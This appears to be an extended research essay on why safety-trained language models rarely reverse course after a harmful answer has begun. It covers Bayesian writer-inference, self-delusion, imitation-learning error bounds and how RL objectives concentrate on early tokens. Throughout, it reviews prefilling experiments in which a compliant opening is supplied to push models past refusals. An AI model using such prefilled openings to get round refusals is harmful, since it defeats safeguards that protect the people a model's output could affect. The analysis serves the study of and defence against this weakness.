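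$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \le \sum_v \big(p(v)-q(v)\big) = 0,$$

and the two sides are equal only when *p* and *q* agree on every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's conditional probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the same identity for whole responses.

In the invented corpus A, a later refusal follows 0.2% of compliant openings, and we can treat that refusal as a single event.

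| Probability the model gives to a later refusal | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.0172 |
| 0.2% | 0.0144 |
| 2% | 0.0280 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives late refusals their true probability. Giving them a tenth of that probability raises the loss by only 0.003, so training corrects this error only weakly. Giving them ten times their true probability raises the loss by almost five times as much.

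Training never makes a model match its training text exactly, but Kalai and colleagues show that a weaker kind of match is much easier to reach. It concerns the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. If the set's total probability under the model differs from its share of the training text, then multiplying every probability in the set by a suitable factor, and adjusting the rest to compensate, would lower the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss should therefore get such totals about right. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often its answers were right. However, a total can be right while individual probabilities within it are wrong, so this does not guarantee the right probability for something as unusual as a late refusal.

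### Rare per sentence and rare per reply

The 0.2% in this example is a rate per reply, while a model chooses token by token. If every sentence has a 1% chance of turning back, the chance of at least one reversal in twenty sentences is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses similar arithmetic to calculate how many steps of a task a model can complete without a mistake. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that every step has succeeded falls to *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. If a sentence counts as a success when it stays on course, setting *s* = 0.5 gives the number of sentences after which a reversal is as likely as not.

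| Chance of reversal per sentence | Chance within 20 sentences | Sentences until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 6,931 |

A low probability of reversing at each token is not enough to make a reversal unlikely over a whole response, because the chances add up. A model could give a reversal a probability of only 1% at each sentence and still reverse in nearly one out of five twenty-sentence responses. If each sentence has twenty tokens, a probability of 0.1% per token would give about a one-in-three chance of a reversal over the same length.

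These figures assume the rate stays the same throughout, which is probably wrong for real writers. Suppose 2% of those who start to comply are ambivalent and have a 50% chance of backing out at each sentence, while the others never do. The rate at the first sentence is again 1%. But half of the ambivalent writers back out there, so the rate falls to about 0.5% at the second sentence and keeps falling. Over twenty sentences, only 2% of the replies reverse, compared with 18% at a constant rate. A model that matched this text would give a reversal less and less probability as compliance went on, because each compliant sentence would be further evidence that the writer was not ambivalent.

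### Inferring the writer from the opening

This idea has a more general form, in which a model predicts text as if it were working out what kind of document it is in. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, considered documents that each follow a hidden "concept". A short biography, for instance, might go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that matches such text predicts with a weighted average over the possible concepts θ:

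$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{next} \mid \theta, \text{text so far})\; p(\theta \mid \text{text so far}).$$

The network doesn't need a part that carries out this calculation, because any model whose probabilities match the text will produce the same result.

Xie and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability of a model such as GPT-3 to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They built a small artificial corpus with hidden concepts, and networks trained on it could learn from examples in the prompt. Networks trained on a version without the concept structure largely lacked this ability. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, and later work has relaxed several of their assumptions.

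The hidden variable can also be the writer. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) generated 10,000 short documents by three types of imaginary author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. The documents were not labeled by author. Andreas trained a small network to predict their tokens, and its internal state at the fifth token predicted the type of author with 98% accuracy. When the network generated documents, 31% were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author, close to each type's one-third share of the training documents. Each token it sampled narrowed the initially open choice of author, and later tokens had to fit the types that remained.

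Bayes' rule shows how much an opening can narrow them. Suppose that 5% of writers would comply with some request and 95% would refuse. A complying writer opens with something like "Sure, here is" with a probability of 0.9, and a refusing writer does so with a probability of 0.001, perhaps as a joke. After such an opening, the probability that the writer is a complying one is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 0.98.$$

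The odds that the writer will comply start at 1 to 19, and the opening multiplies them by 900, to about 47 to 1. If a refusing writer would keep up the joke for another sentence only one time in ten, a second compliant sentence raises the odds to about 474 to 1.

This result depends heavily on the 0.001 probability that someone who means to refuse starts by agreeing. If that probability were 5%, the probability of a complying writer would be 49% instead of 98%. The result depends just as heavily on the initial 5% probability of a complying writer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe post-training as drawing out and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many a model learned to simulate in pretraining. In the example, this would make a complying writer less likely before the response starts. If post-training cut the initial probability from 5%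 to 0.1%, the same opening would raise it to only 47%.

Some evidence suggests that large models adjust in this gradual way. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) compared how well a model predicted text that it had written in a role, with and without the instruction to play that role. Without the instruction, the model gave the opening tokens much lower probabilities. The gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens. The paper suggests that the model is making a Bayesian update about who is writing, but describes this interpretation as speculative.

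### When a model's own words count as evidence

The argument so far applies equally to text that someone else wrote. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that arises when the model writes the text itself. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, which leave out what the expert knew, learns that the box someone opens always contains the prize.

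When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still one half. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was, but the model draws the same inference from its own random choice. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

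The correct treatment is to regard the model's own action as an intervention, written do(*a*), meaning something that it imposed from outside the process that produced the data. For a hidden fact θ and an action *a*, the two treatments give

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta).$$

In the refusal example, a model that treats "Sure, here is" as evidence about the writer assigns a 98% probability to the writer complying. If it treated those words as an intervention, that probability would stay at 5%, and the most likely continuation would be what a refusing writer would write after finding them already on the page.

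Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling problem with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert the model imitated chose the best machine 60% of the time. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, one of three runs settled on the best machine. Another chose the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on the best machine. The model learned from the payouts in both cases, but when it treated its choices as evidence, repeated choices could outweigh the payouts.

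*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually looked it up, so in ordinary text the name is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model may then continue as if Maxwell were the author.

The model can be wrong about a fact like this, but it can't be wrong about the writer's intention, because the response has no real writer. In the refusal example, a model that samples its own openings starts affirmatively in about 4.6% of responses, and it nearly always complies after such an opening. Overall, about 5% of its responses comply, the same share as among human writers. The shares no longer match when a user supplies the affirmative opening, because every response then begins in a way the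 model would rarely have chosen. Most experiments on refusals supply the opening, so they measure how a model continues it, not how often the model would produce that opening on its own.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching, which is a form of training. The model predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action, which stays in the record. The expert then shows what they would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. A language model trained this way would write some tokens, and a person would supply the right next token after whatever it had written. Tokens from the user would still count as ordinary evidence.

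Recorded text can't provide such lessons because once the model picks a token that the original author did not, the rest of the author's text no longer shows what should come next. Ortega and colleagues described it as an open problem to learn the correct treatment from recordings alone, and one that more data of the same kind would not solve. They expect the error to be small when the context already reveals most of what the writer knew or intended, since the model's own words then add little to it.

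Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a predictive model on its own actions and their results removes this kind of delusion in the limit, without an expert. They also reduced it this way in small networks that played simple games. Reinforcement learning gives language models similar feedback, but only for openings they produce.

Experiments with longer records fit the idea that models use their own past output as a guide to what comes next. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers and had them keep a running total over many turns. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and the effect also appeared in larger models. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a record full of errors with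 more errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had weakened their tendency to produce likely continuations, or because they worked out each new answer without using the earlier ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that the difficulty of the step matters, because models that lose track of a sum can still keep a counter that only goes up by one.

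Post-training may also change how a model responds to its own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B responses that it and four other models had written to the same prompts. The post-trained version predicted more confidently after its own text than after the other models' text. The base version showed almost no difference, which would be expected if pretraining gives no incentive to distinguish a model's own text from anyone else's. In another model family, the difference appeared after training on example responses, before any reinforcement learning.

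A model that recognizes its own words could in principle give less weight to an opening that someone else inserted. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked the post-trained Llama to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is", its later predictions were less certain than when the prompt had asked about haggis. When asked afterwards, the model could often tell whether someone had started its answer for it. But it continued the answer less confidently rather than changing course, and the topics were harmless. Words the model chose itself made it more confident, so the experiment gives no sign that it discounts them.

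### What imitation learners do not see

Robots trained by demonstration can have a related problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied a learner that copies an expert's actions, such as steering a car. A good driver seldom drifts toward the edge of the road, so the demonstrations contain few examples of steering back. If a small mistake takes the learner there, it has not learned how to recover, and further mistakes become likely.

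If the learner errs with probability ε in situations that the expert visits, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average over *T* steps. The *T* is squared because the chance of a first mistake is about *T*ε, and up to *T* steps may go wrong after it. With a 0.1% error rate and 100 steps, this bound allows an average of ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if each mistake stayed isolated. If the learner can return within a few steps to situations that the expert visits, the average number of mistakes grows only in proportion to *T*.

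Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, an expert says what to do in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples together. The method beat earlier ones at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

Pretraining is a form of imitation in which the demonstrations are finished texts. Writers who edit their work seldom show how to withdraw a statement, just as good drivers seldom show how to get back on the road. When the model makes a mistake, it therefore has to continue the text after seeing few examples of how to correct one.

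The *T*² bound is higher than it needs to be for language models, however. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that a learner trained with the logarithmic loss, which is used in pretraining, can match an expert's whole sequences with a guarantee that does not weaken as they get longer. The guarantee holds only if some setting of the learner's weights can reproduce the expert exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied learners that cannot do this, the more realistic case for a model of all internet text. They proved that error can then grow with length, and that no training objective that adds up losses token by token can fully avoid this growth.

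Even a model that met the condition would have continuation bias, because it would reproduce text that carries on after a compliant opening. Better prediction reduces the drift that DAgger was meant to correct, but it also makes the model better at imitating writers who do not reverse course. Ortega and colleagues draw the same contrast for self-delusion, the problem they study. It persists however capable the learner is, whereas DAgger loses its advantage once a learner can predict the expert perfectly.

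### Unfamiliar openings and imperfect models

The loss formula weights each beginning by how often it occurs in the training text. A beginning that never occurs has no weight, so the loss does not determine what the model should predict after it. Almost any opening longer than a few sentences is new, as is a dangerous answer that begins in the voice of an assistant that normally refuses. The model's predictions after a new beginning depend on which familiar texts the network treats as similar.

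The model may still infer the right kind of document. Xie and colleagues studied this issue using prompts that string unrelated examples together, such as a sentence about Einstein's nationality followed by one about Gandhi's, which would be odd in a biography. They proved that a model can identify the shared pattern if the evidence in the examples outweighs the confusion from the unnatural joins. A fluent harmful opening probably provides strong evidence about the kind of document it belongs to. But the proof assumes a model that fits its training text exactly, and it covers only stylized text, so it makes the inference plausible for real openings but doesn't guarantee it.

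Trained models can also underestimate the probability of rare sequences. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used one language model to generate an artificial language, so that they knew the true probability of every sequence, and trained other models on it. These models gave new sequences from the language too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sequences. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not remove it. If the same is true of late refusals, models may make them even less likely than they are in the training text. However, the models in the study were small by current standards, and they gave too much probability to garbled sequences, so the missing probability may not have gone to smooth continuations.

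Larger base models show a drift that fits the simple account less well. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang had models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. The entropy of the models' predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, kept rising as they wrote, while their loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Entropy probably rises because a model occasionally samples a rare token, one that appeared too rarely in training for the model to continue it well. Larger models did only slightly better on ordinary prose.

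A base model writing freely therefore does not become steadily more confident as it goes. Lyu and colleagues found that confidence rose after the first few tokens, but they measured it on prewritten texts. Higher entropy does not imply more reversals, since a text can become incoherent without retracting anything. Post-training lowers entropy, and Cao and colleagues found that the largest instruction-tuned models have too little of it.

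### Writers who correct themselves

Inference about the writer can also raise the probability of a correction. An opening that contains a plain mistake could come from someone who never noticed it or from someone who is about to fix it. Suppose that 80% of the texts with a certain mistake come from writers who leave it in, and the other 20% are reasoning traces in which the writer corrects it in the next sentence 70% of the time. A model that matched these frequencies would correct the mistake in the next sentence 14% of the time. If reasoning traces made up 60% of such texts, the figure would be 42%.

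The same training objective can therefore produce a model that continues what it has started or one that reverses course, depending on its training text. It could also produce a model that corrects its arithmetic but still completes harmful answers, because reasoning traces contain many examples of corrected arithmetic and probably few of harmful answers abandoned partway through.

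## Why training after pretraining leaves later tokens largely unchanged

Even if pretraining makes a model unlikely to reverse course, developers could in principle train that tendency away. In the strongest form of the rival explanation, the tendency comes from pretraining but persists because post-training fails to remove it. A model would then finish a harmful answer it has begun because nobody trained it to stop partway through. Researchers have tested this idea by comparing post-trained models with their base models at each token of a response.

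### Where post-trained and base models differ

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the same text to the base model and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. On average, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens had clearly shifted, and the differences shrank as the response went on.

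The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "Here", but they also included "However", "cannot" and "sorry", so post-training does affect some of the words a reversal would need. Lin and colleagues compared the models only on responses the chat model had written itself, so their figures are weak evidence about what happens after an opening the chat model would not have written.

Qi and colleagues, who introduced the idea of shallow alignment, made the comparison on harmful answers instead. They took their 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer already written, and calculated at every position *k* of the answer

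$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{post}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where *x* is the instruction and *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *k*. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the post-trained models predicted its next token much as their base models did.

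Post-training can change the model's behavior somewhat even when the divergence is small. Suppose the base model gives a reversal a probability of 0.1% at some token. If post-training raises that to 1% and leaves everything else in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.014, whereas raising it to 50% gives about 2.8. Low divergence at later tokens therefore means the post-trained model does not usually reverse there, but it could still reverse ten times as often as the base model.

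A larger divergence also doesn't prove that reversals became more common. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports a divergence for Llama 3.1 8B of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones. If reversals accounted for all of the later divergence, their probability could have risen from 0.1% to about 13%. They probably account for much less of it, because the two models also differed in their predictions of punctuation, formatting and common words.

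### Base models that begin with a refusal

Qi and colleagues also started base models' responses with a few words of refusal, let the models continue, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the outputs were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful outputs for three of the five openings they tried.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
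| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Across all five openings, the share of harmful outputs ranged from 2.1% to 16.4% for Llama and from 1.0% to 14.1% for Gemma. With its most effective opening, the base version of Gemma produced harmful outputs less often (1.0%) than the post-trained version did without any opening (2.1%).

These results support the prediction that models persist in refusing as they do in complying. The base models had no post-training that could have taught them to stick to a refusal, and without an opening they usually complied. A few words were enough to change the outcome for most instructions, as the argument from text statistics predicts. The wording also mattered, as expected if a model infers the writer's intentions from the opening. People apologize before saying many kinds of things, but "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely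 begins a helpful answer. For Llama, that opening cut the odds of a harmful output about a hundredfold. Qi and colleagues found that post-trained models, in turn, often continued a harmful answer once it had begun.

The experiment does not show that the two tendencies are equally strong. GPT-4 judged only whether an output was harmful, so a base model that stopped refusing and drifted onto a harmless subject would still have counted as safe.

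The results suggest that post-training can easily make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few words of refusal at the start of a response. The tendencies the model learned in pretraining will then produce most of the rest of the refusal.

### Training seldom visits a bad opening

With *h* for a harmful answer and *h*₁ for its first token, the chain rule gives

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

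Qi and colleagues point out that training could drive the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero while leaving the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The model would then never produce the harmful answer on its own, but would always complete it if someone else supplied the first token. A test that lets the model respond normally could not distinguish this model from one that had learned to abandon a harmful answer after starting it.

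Both causes that Qi and colleagues named make training likely to stop at this point. Example responses refuse from the start, so a model that imitates them learns to complete a refusal but gets no practice at abandoning a harmful answer. To get examples of recovery, the researchers had to artificially join harmful text to a refusal, and they describe the result as not even coherent natural language.

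Reinforcement learning gives a model hardly any practice at reversing course after it starts a harmful answer. Suppose a model that has learned to refuse still begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, and reverses in one of every 1,000 such cases. It would have to write ten million responses, on average, to produce one reversal that training could reward. In the other 999 cases, the low score counts against every token in the response, including the opening, so the model starts harmful answers even less often and has fewer chances to practice reversing them.

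Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, is a partial exception. The rejected response can be a full harmful answer, so the training data can include text that has started badly. Training makes the later tokens of that answer less probable, but doesn't show the model what to write in their place.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured this effect on unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, standard DPO lowered the log probability of the actual next token by 3.3 on average, making a typical token about 27 times less probable. Training in stages increased the reduction to 9.0, or a factor of about 8,000. Training can therefore greatly change the probabilities of tokens well beyond the first few. However, some of the lost probability may have gone to other ways of continuing the same answer, so the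 figures don't establish a rise in refusals.

Preference data may itself encourage training that mainly affects early tokens. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that preferred and rejected responses often differ mainly in their early tokens. If a refusal and a harmful answer already differ in their first words, a model can learn to prefer the refusal without learning much from the later tokens.

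### What the reward objective favors after a bad opening

Perhaps the penalty for drifting from a reference model also prevents reversals. The exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective shows when it would. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Define a new distribution that reweights the reference model's responses by their reward, with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities add up to one:

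$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is *p*\*.

Now consider only responses that share a bad opening *o*. Suppose that all those that reverse earn one reward and all those that continue earn another. When we divide the probability of reversing by the probability of continuing, *Z* and the probability of the opening both cancel:

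$$\frac{p^*(\text{reverse}\mid o)}{p^*(\text{continue}\mid o)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{reverse}\mid o)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{continue}\mid o)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{reverse}}-r_{\text{continue}}}{\beta}\right).$$

The ideal odds of a reversal are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the extra reward for reversing. The ideal odds below assume that the reference model is the base model and that reversing earns one more unit of reward than continuing.

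| Base model's odds of reversing | Ideal odds with β = 0.1 | Ideal odds with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 22 to 1 | 1 to 7 |
| 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 4.5 | 1 to 674 |

If the base model's odds of reversing are 1 to 1,000, the ideal model reverses about 96% of the time when β is 0.1 but only 13% when β is 0.2. Reversing and not reversing are equally likely when β is about 0.145. The rarity of reversals in pretraining text therefore affects even a perfectly optimized model, but a weak enough penalty or a large enough reward can overcome it. If the reference model has already had imitation training, its odds replace the base model's.

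The incentive to reach the ideal odds is weaker when the bad opening is rarer, although the ideal odds themselves stay the same. At a β of 0.1, a model that keeps the base odds of 1 to 1,000 falls short of the best achievable value by about 0.31 units of reward whenever the bad opening occurs. If that happens in one response per million, the average loss is only 0.0000003. Training on a limited number of sampled responses would almost certainly miss a loss this small, so the model may never practice a reversal even when the objective favors it.

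The drift penalty has the same limitation. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual penalty covers only inputs from the task being trained, so it protects behavior on an earlier task only if the two tasks are similar enough. Neither the reward nor the penalty directly affects how the model continues from an opening that never comes up in training. That continuation depends on how changes from training on other openings carry over, since the same weights compute every token.

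Even recipes that drop the penalty may change the model only slightly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends toward solutions close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task, while imitation training could move much further away. If a model can earn a high reward just by changing how it opens a response, this kind of reinforcement learning is unlikely to change how it continues from a given opening.

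### Why the training signal fades along a response

The gradient determines how training adjusts each of the model's weights. In imitation training, if the model gives the right next token a probability of *p*, the push to raise that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. The push is therefore 99 times as strong at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.99.

Lyu and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes their argument about refusals. If a base model is almost certain of a refusal's later tokens, it gets almost no gradient from them, whether it is trained by imitation or DPO. If the training steps are small enough, its predictions at those positions stay close to where they started.

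The theorem overstates the effect for real models. At the average probability of about 0.5 that Lyu and colleagues measured, the training signal is still half its maximum. Even a stronger signal from the later tokens of a refusal would mostly improve the model's refusals, without giving it practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning, which uses a score for the whole response, by tracking how the response's expected harm changes with each token. A position's contribution to the gradient is the covariance between this expected harm and the direction in weight space that makes the chosen token more probable. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to the gradient.

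For example, suppose a model starts half its responses with "I" and half with "Sure", and 1% of the first group and 99% of the second turn out harmful. The first token moves the expected harm from 0.5 to either 0.01 or 0.99, so it accounts for 96% of the variance in harm, and all the later tokens together account for 4%. Young calls the point after which harm is fully settled the harm horizon, and proves that positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. Shallow alignment would then be the best solution to the usual objective, and better optimization or more data of the same kind would not change it.

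This seems to contradict the calculation above, in which the best solution reversed course at odds of 22 to 1. The results differ because here, a response that turns back beyond the harm horizon scores no better than one that carries on. With no gap in reward, the ideal odds equal the reference odds. Equal rewards may be reasonable if the opening already contains dangerous information, but they make less sense after "Sure, here is", when the model has revealed nothing yet and a refusal would still prevent the harm.

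After such an opening, whether the response is harmful may be settled only because the model almost never reverses course. In that case, the harm horizon is partly a product of continuation bias. A model that occasionally reversed would get some training signal, and Young's bound on the gradient shrinks gradually as later tokens matter less, rather than dropping to zero. The two explanations can therefore reinforce each other, because when reversals are rare, training has few to reward and does little to make them more common.

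Young also predicts that later tokens will change somewhat as a side effect, because all positions share the same weights, but that these changes will not make refusals more likely. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* partly tests this by starting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses with the first four tokens of harmful answers. It then exaggerates the effects of post-training by lowering the scores of tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the post-trained model did. This reduced the share of harmful results from 47.5% to 0.2%. The changes after the fourth token must therefore have favored safer responses, though they were too weak to produce them reliably. But four tokens may still fall within the harm horizon, so this doesn't settle what happens after longer openings.

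The earlier paper *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats refusal as an absorbing state, a state the model never leaves once it enters. In this theory, repeated small increases in the probability of staying in that state eventually make refusals permanent. A response that had begun to refuse would therefore keep refusing, but one that had begun to comply would first have to reach the refusing state. Young's analysis explains why ordinary training may not provide a way to reach it.

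### Early tokens or early decisions

The first tokens may change most because that is where a model usually decides whether to help. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment before giving its decision, which moved the largest changes later, along with the decision. The model diverged from a version without the safety training throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and progressively less afterward.

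The pattern also appears in models that do not have to write from left to right. *A2D* (2025) compared two diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order, with their base versions. Whatever the order, divergence was high in the earliest steps and then declined rapidly, so the early steps matter even when they do not produce the first words.

Uncertainty may also explain the pattern. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and post-trained models disagree more often where the base model is less sure of the next token. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured uncertainty with a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

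Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3-70B write responses, with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying a single word whenever the base model's next-word prediction was very uncertain. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor fell as it continued. This suggests that the base model could already produce a focused continuation and needed only the right start.

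Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually declined over the course of a response in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. Cao, Valiant and Liang found instead that base models' entropy rose as they wrote. The sampling method may explain part of the conflict. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens, those that together made up 90% of the probability, which excluded many of the rare tokens that could change the direction of a text.

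Training on other kinds of data changes later tokens a good deal. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on mathematical reasoning and found that imitation shifted token rankings at many positions throughout a response, while reinforcement learning shifted far fewer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with imitation altering many words that came from the style of the training data. Post-training can clearly change later tokens when its examples differ from the base model's usual output throughout, but a stock refusal differs mainly at the start.

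Some safety training now uses longer responses that explain their reasoning, and this training changes later tokens too. Models trained on the examples in *FalseReject* (2025) diverged from their base models well beyond the first five tokens, and more than the official post-trained versions did. But *FalseReject* measured this divergence on 1,000 responses classified as refusals. The models learned to write different refusals, which need not make them better at abandoning a harmful answer.

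*SAVeR²* (2026) trained a reasoning model with rewards that a program can check. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts. This is good evidence against the idea that all post-training is shallow. A separate test, using responses that begin badly, would be needed to tell how much of the change helps the model reverse course.

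*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared how imitation, imitation with reasoning, and preference training change the network itself in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Training on reasoning consistently produced a distinct way of computing refusals. No method simultaneously spread refusal across many components, preserved general ability and left the behavior easy to correct with small edits.

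Post-training may also have taught models more than their continuations show. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, researchers inserted the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a response. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal signals of harm to tell harmful responses from harmless ones more than 99.5% of the time.

Inserting the same tokens also led most of the well-aligned models to refuse partway through a harmful answer with no change to their weights, so these models could still refuse at that point. Their training had tied refusal to the start of a turn, where nearly all the refusals in training occurred.

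## At what point a response becomes hard to turn back

A model that can still refuse partway through an answer may be much likelier to do so at some points than at others. To follow this along a response, let *V*<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the response turns to a refusal by some fixed later point, such as the end of the sentence, given the prompt and the first *t* tokens. Researchers can estimate it by stopping a response after *t* tokens, having the model finish it many times, and counting the refusals. The chain rule links each value to the next:

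$$V_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_t)\; V_{t+1}(v).$$

Here *V*<sub>t+1</sub>(*v*) is the probability of a refusal once token *v* has been written. The current value is the average of the possible next values, weighted by each token's probability. A response can therefore become harder to turn back only at a token where another choice would have made a refusal more likely.

### One response from Claude 3.5 Haiku

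In a 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers followed the delayed refusal mentioned earlier almost word by word. The request disguised its key word, so the model had to piece it together before it could answer. The researchers traced the model's features, patterns of activity in the network that they could match to a concept, and graphed how these features influenced each output word.

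| Point in the response | Signs that the model recognized the problem | Chance of turning to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the key word | None. The model assembled the word in pieces and never represented it as a whole | No sign of one |
| Just after the key word | Two refusal-related features, at about 30% and 10% of their strength for an undisguised request | No strong pathway toward one |
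| After restating the request | Features for the dangerous request, at about 80% | About 5% that the next word starts a refusal |
| One word later | | About 30% of completions avoid the specifics |
| After the first specific detail | | Close to zero until the clause or sentence ends |
| Start of the next sentence | Features for harmful requests promote "However" | The model refuses |

Late recognition explains the first two rows. The researchers suspected that the model had identified the subject but had not connected it with the request for instructions until it restated that request in its own words. To test this, they activated a feature that combines the two, at ten times the strength it later reached, while the model was processing the key word. The model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the subject alone never raised the chance of a refusal above 6%.

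After the restatement, the model usually carried on, even though it now had most of the signals that lead it to refuse a plain request. The 5% is the probability of a single word and the 30% is a share of whole completions, so they are not quite the same measure. Grammar may account for some of the difference. Straight after the restatement, the model has to break off the sentence to refuse. One word later, the sentence needs an object, and the model can supply a vague one and add that it will not go into detail.

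At that point the most likely next word, with a probability of 56%, was the first specific detail. Once the model had written it, the chance of a refusal within the sentence was close to zero. The average chance across all possible next words was 30%, so the other words must have led to a refusal about 68% of the time (0.30 / 0.44). Whether the model gave the information in that sentence therefore depended largely on the random choice of one word.

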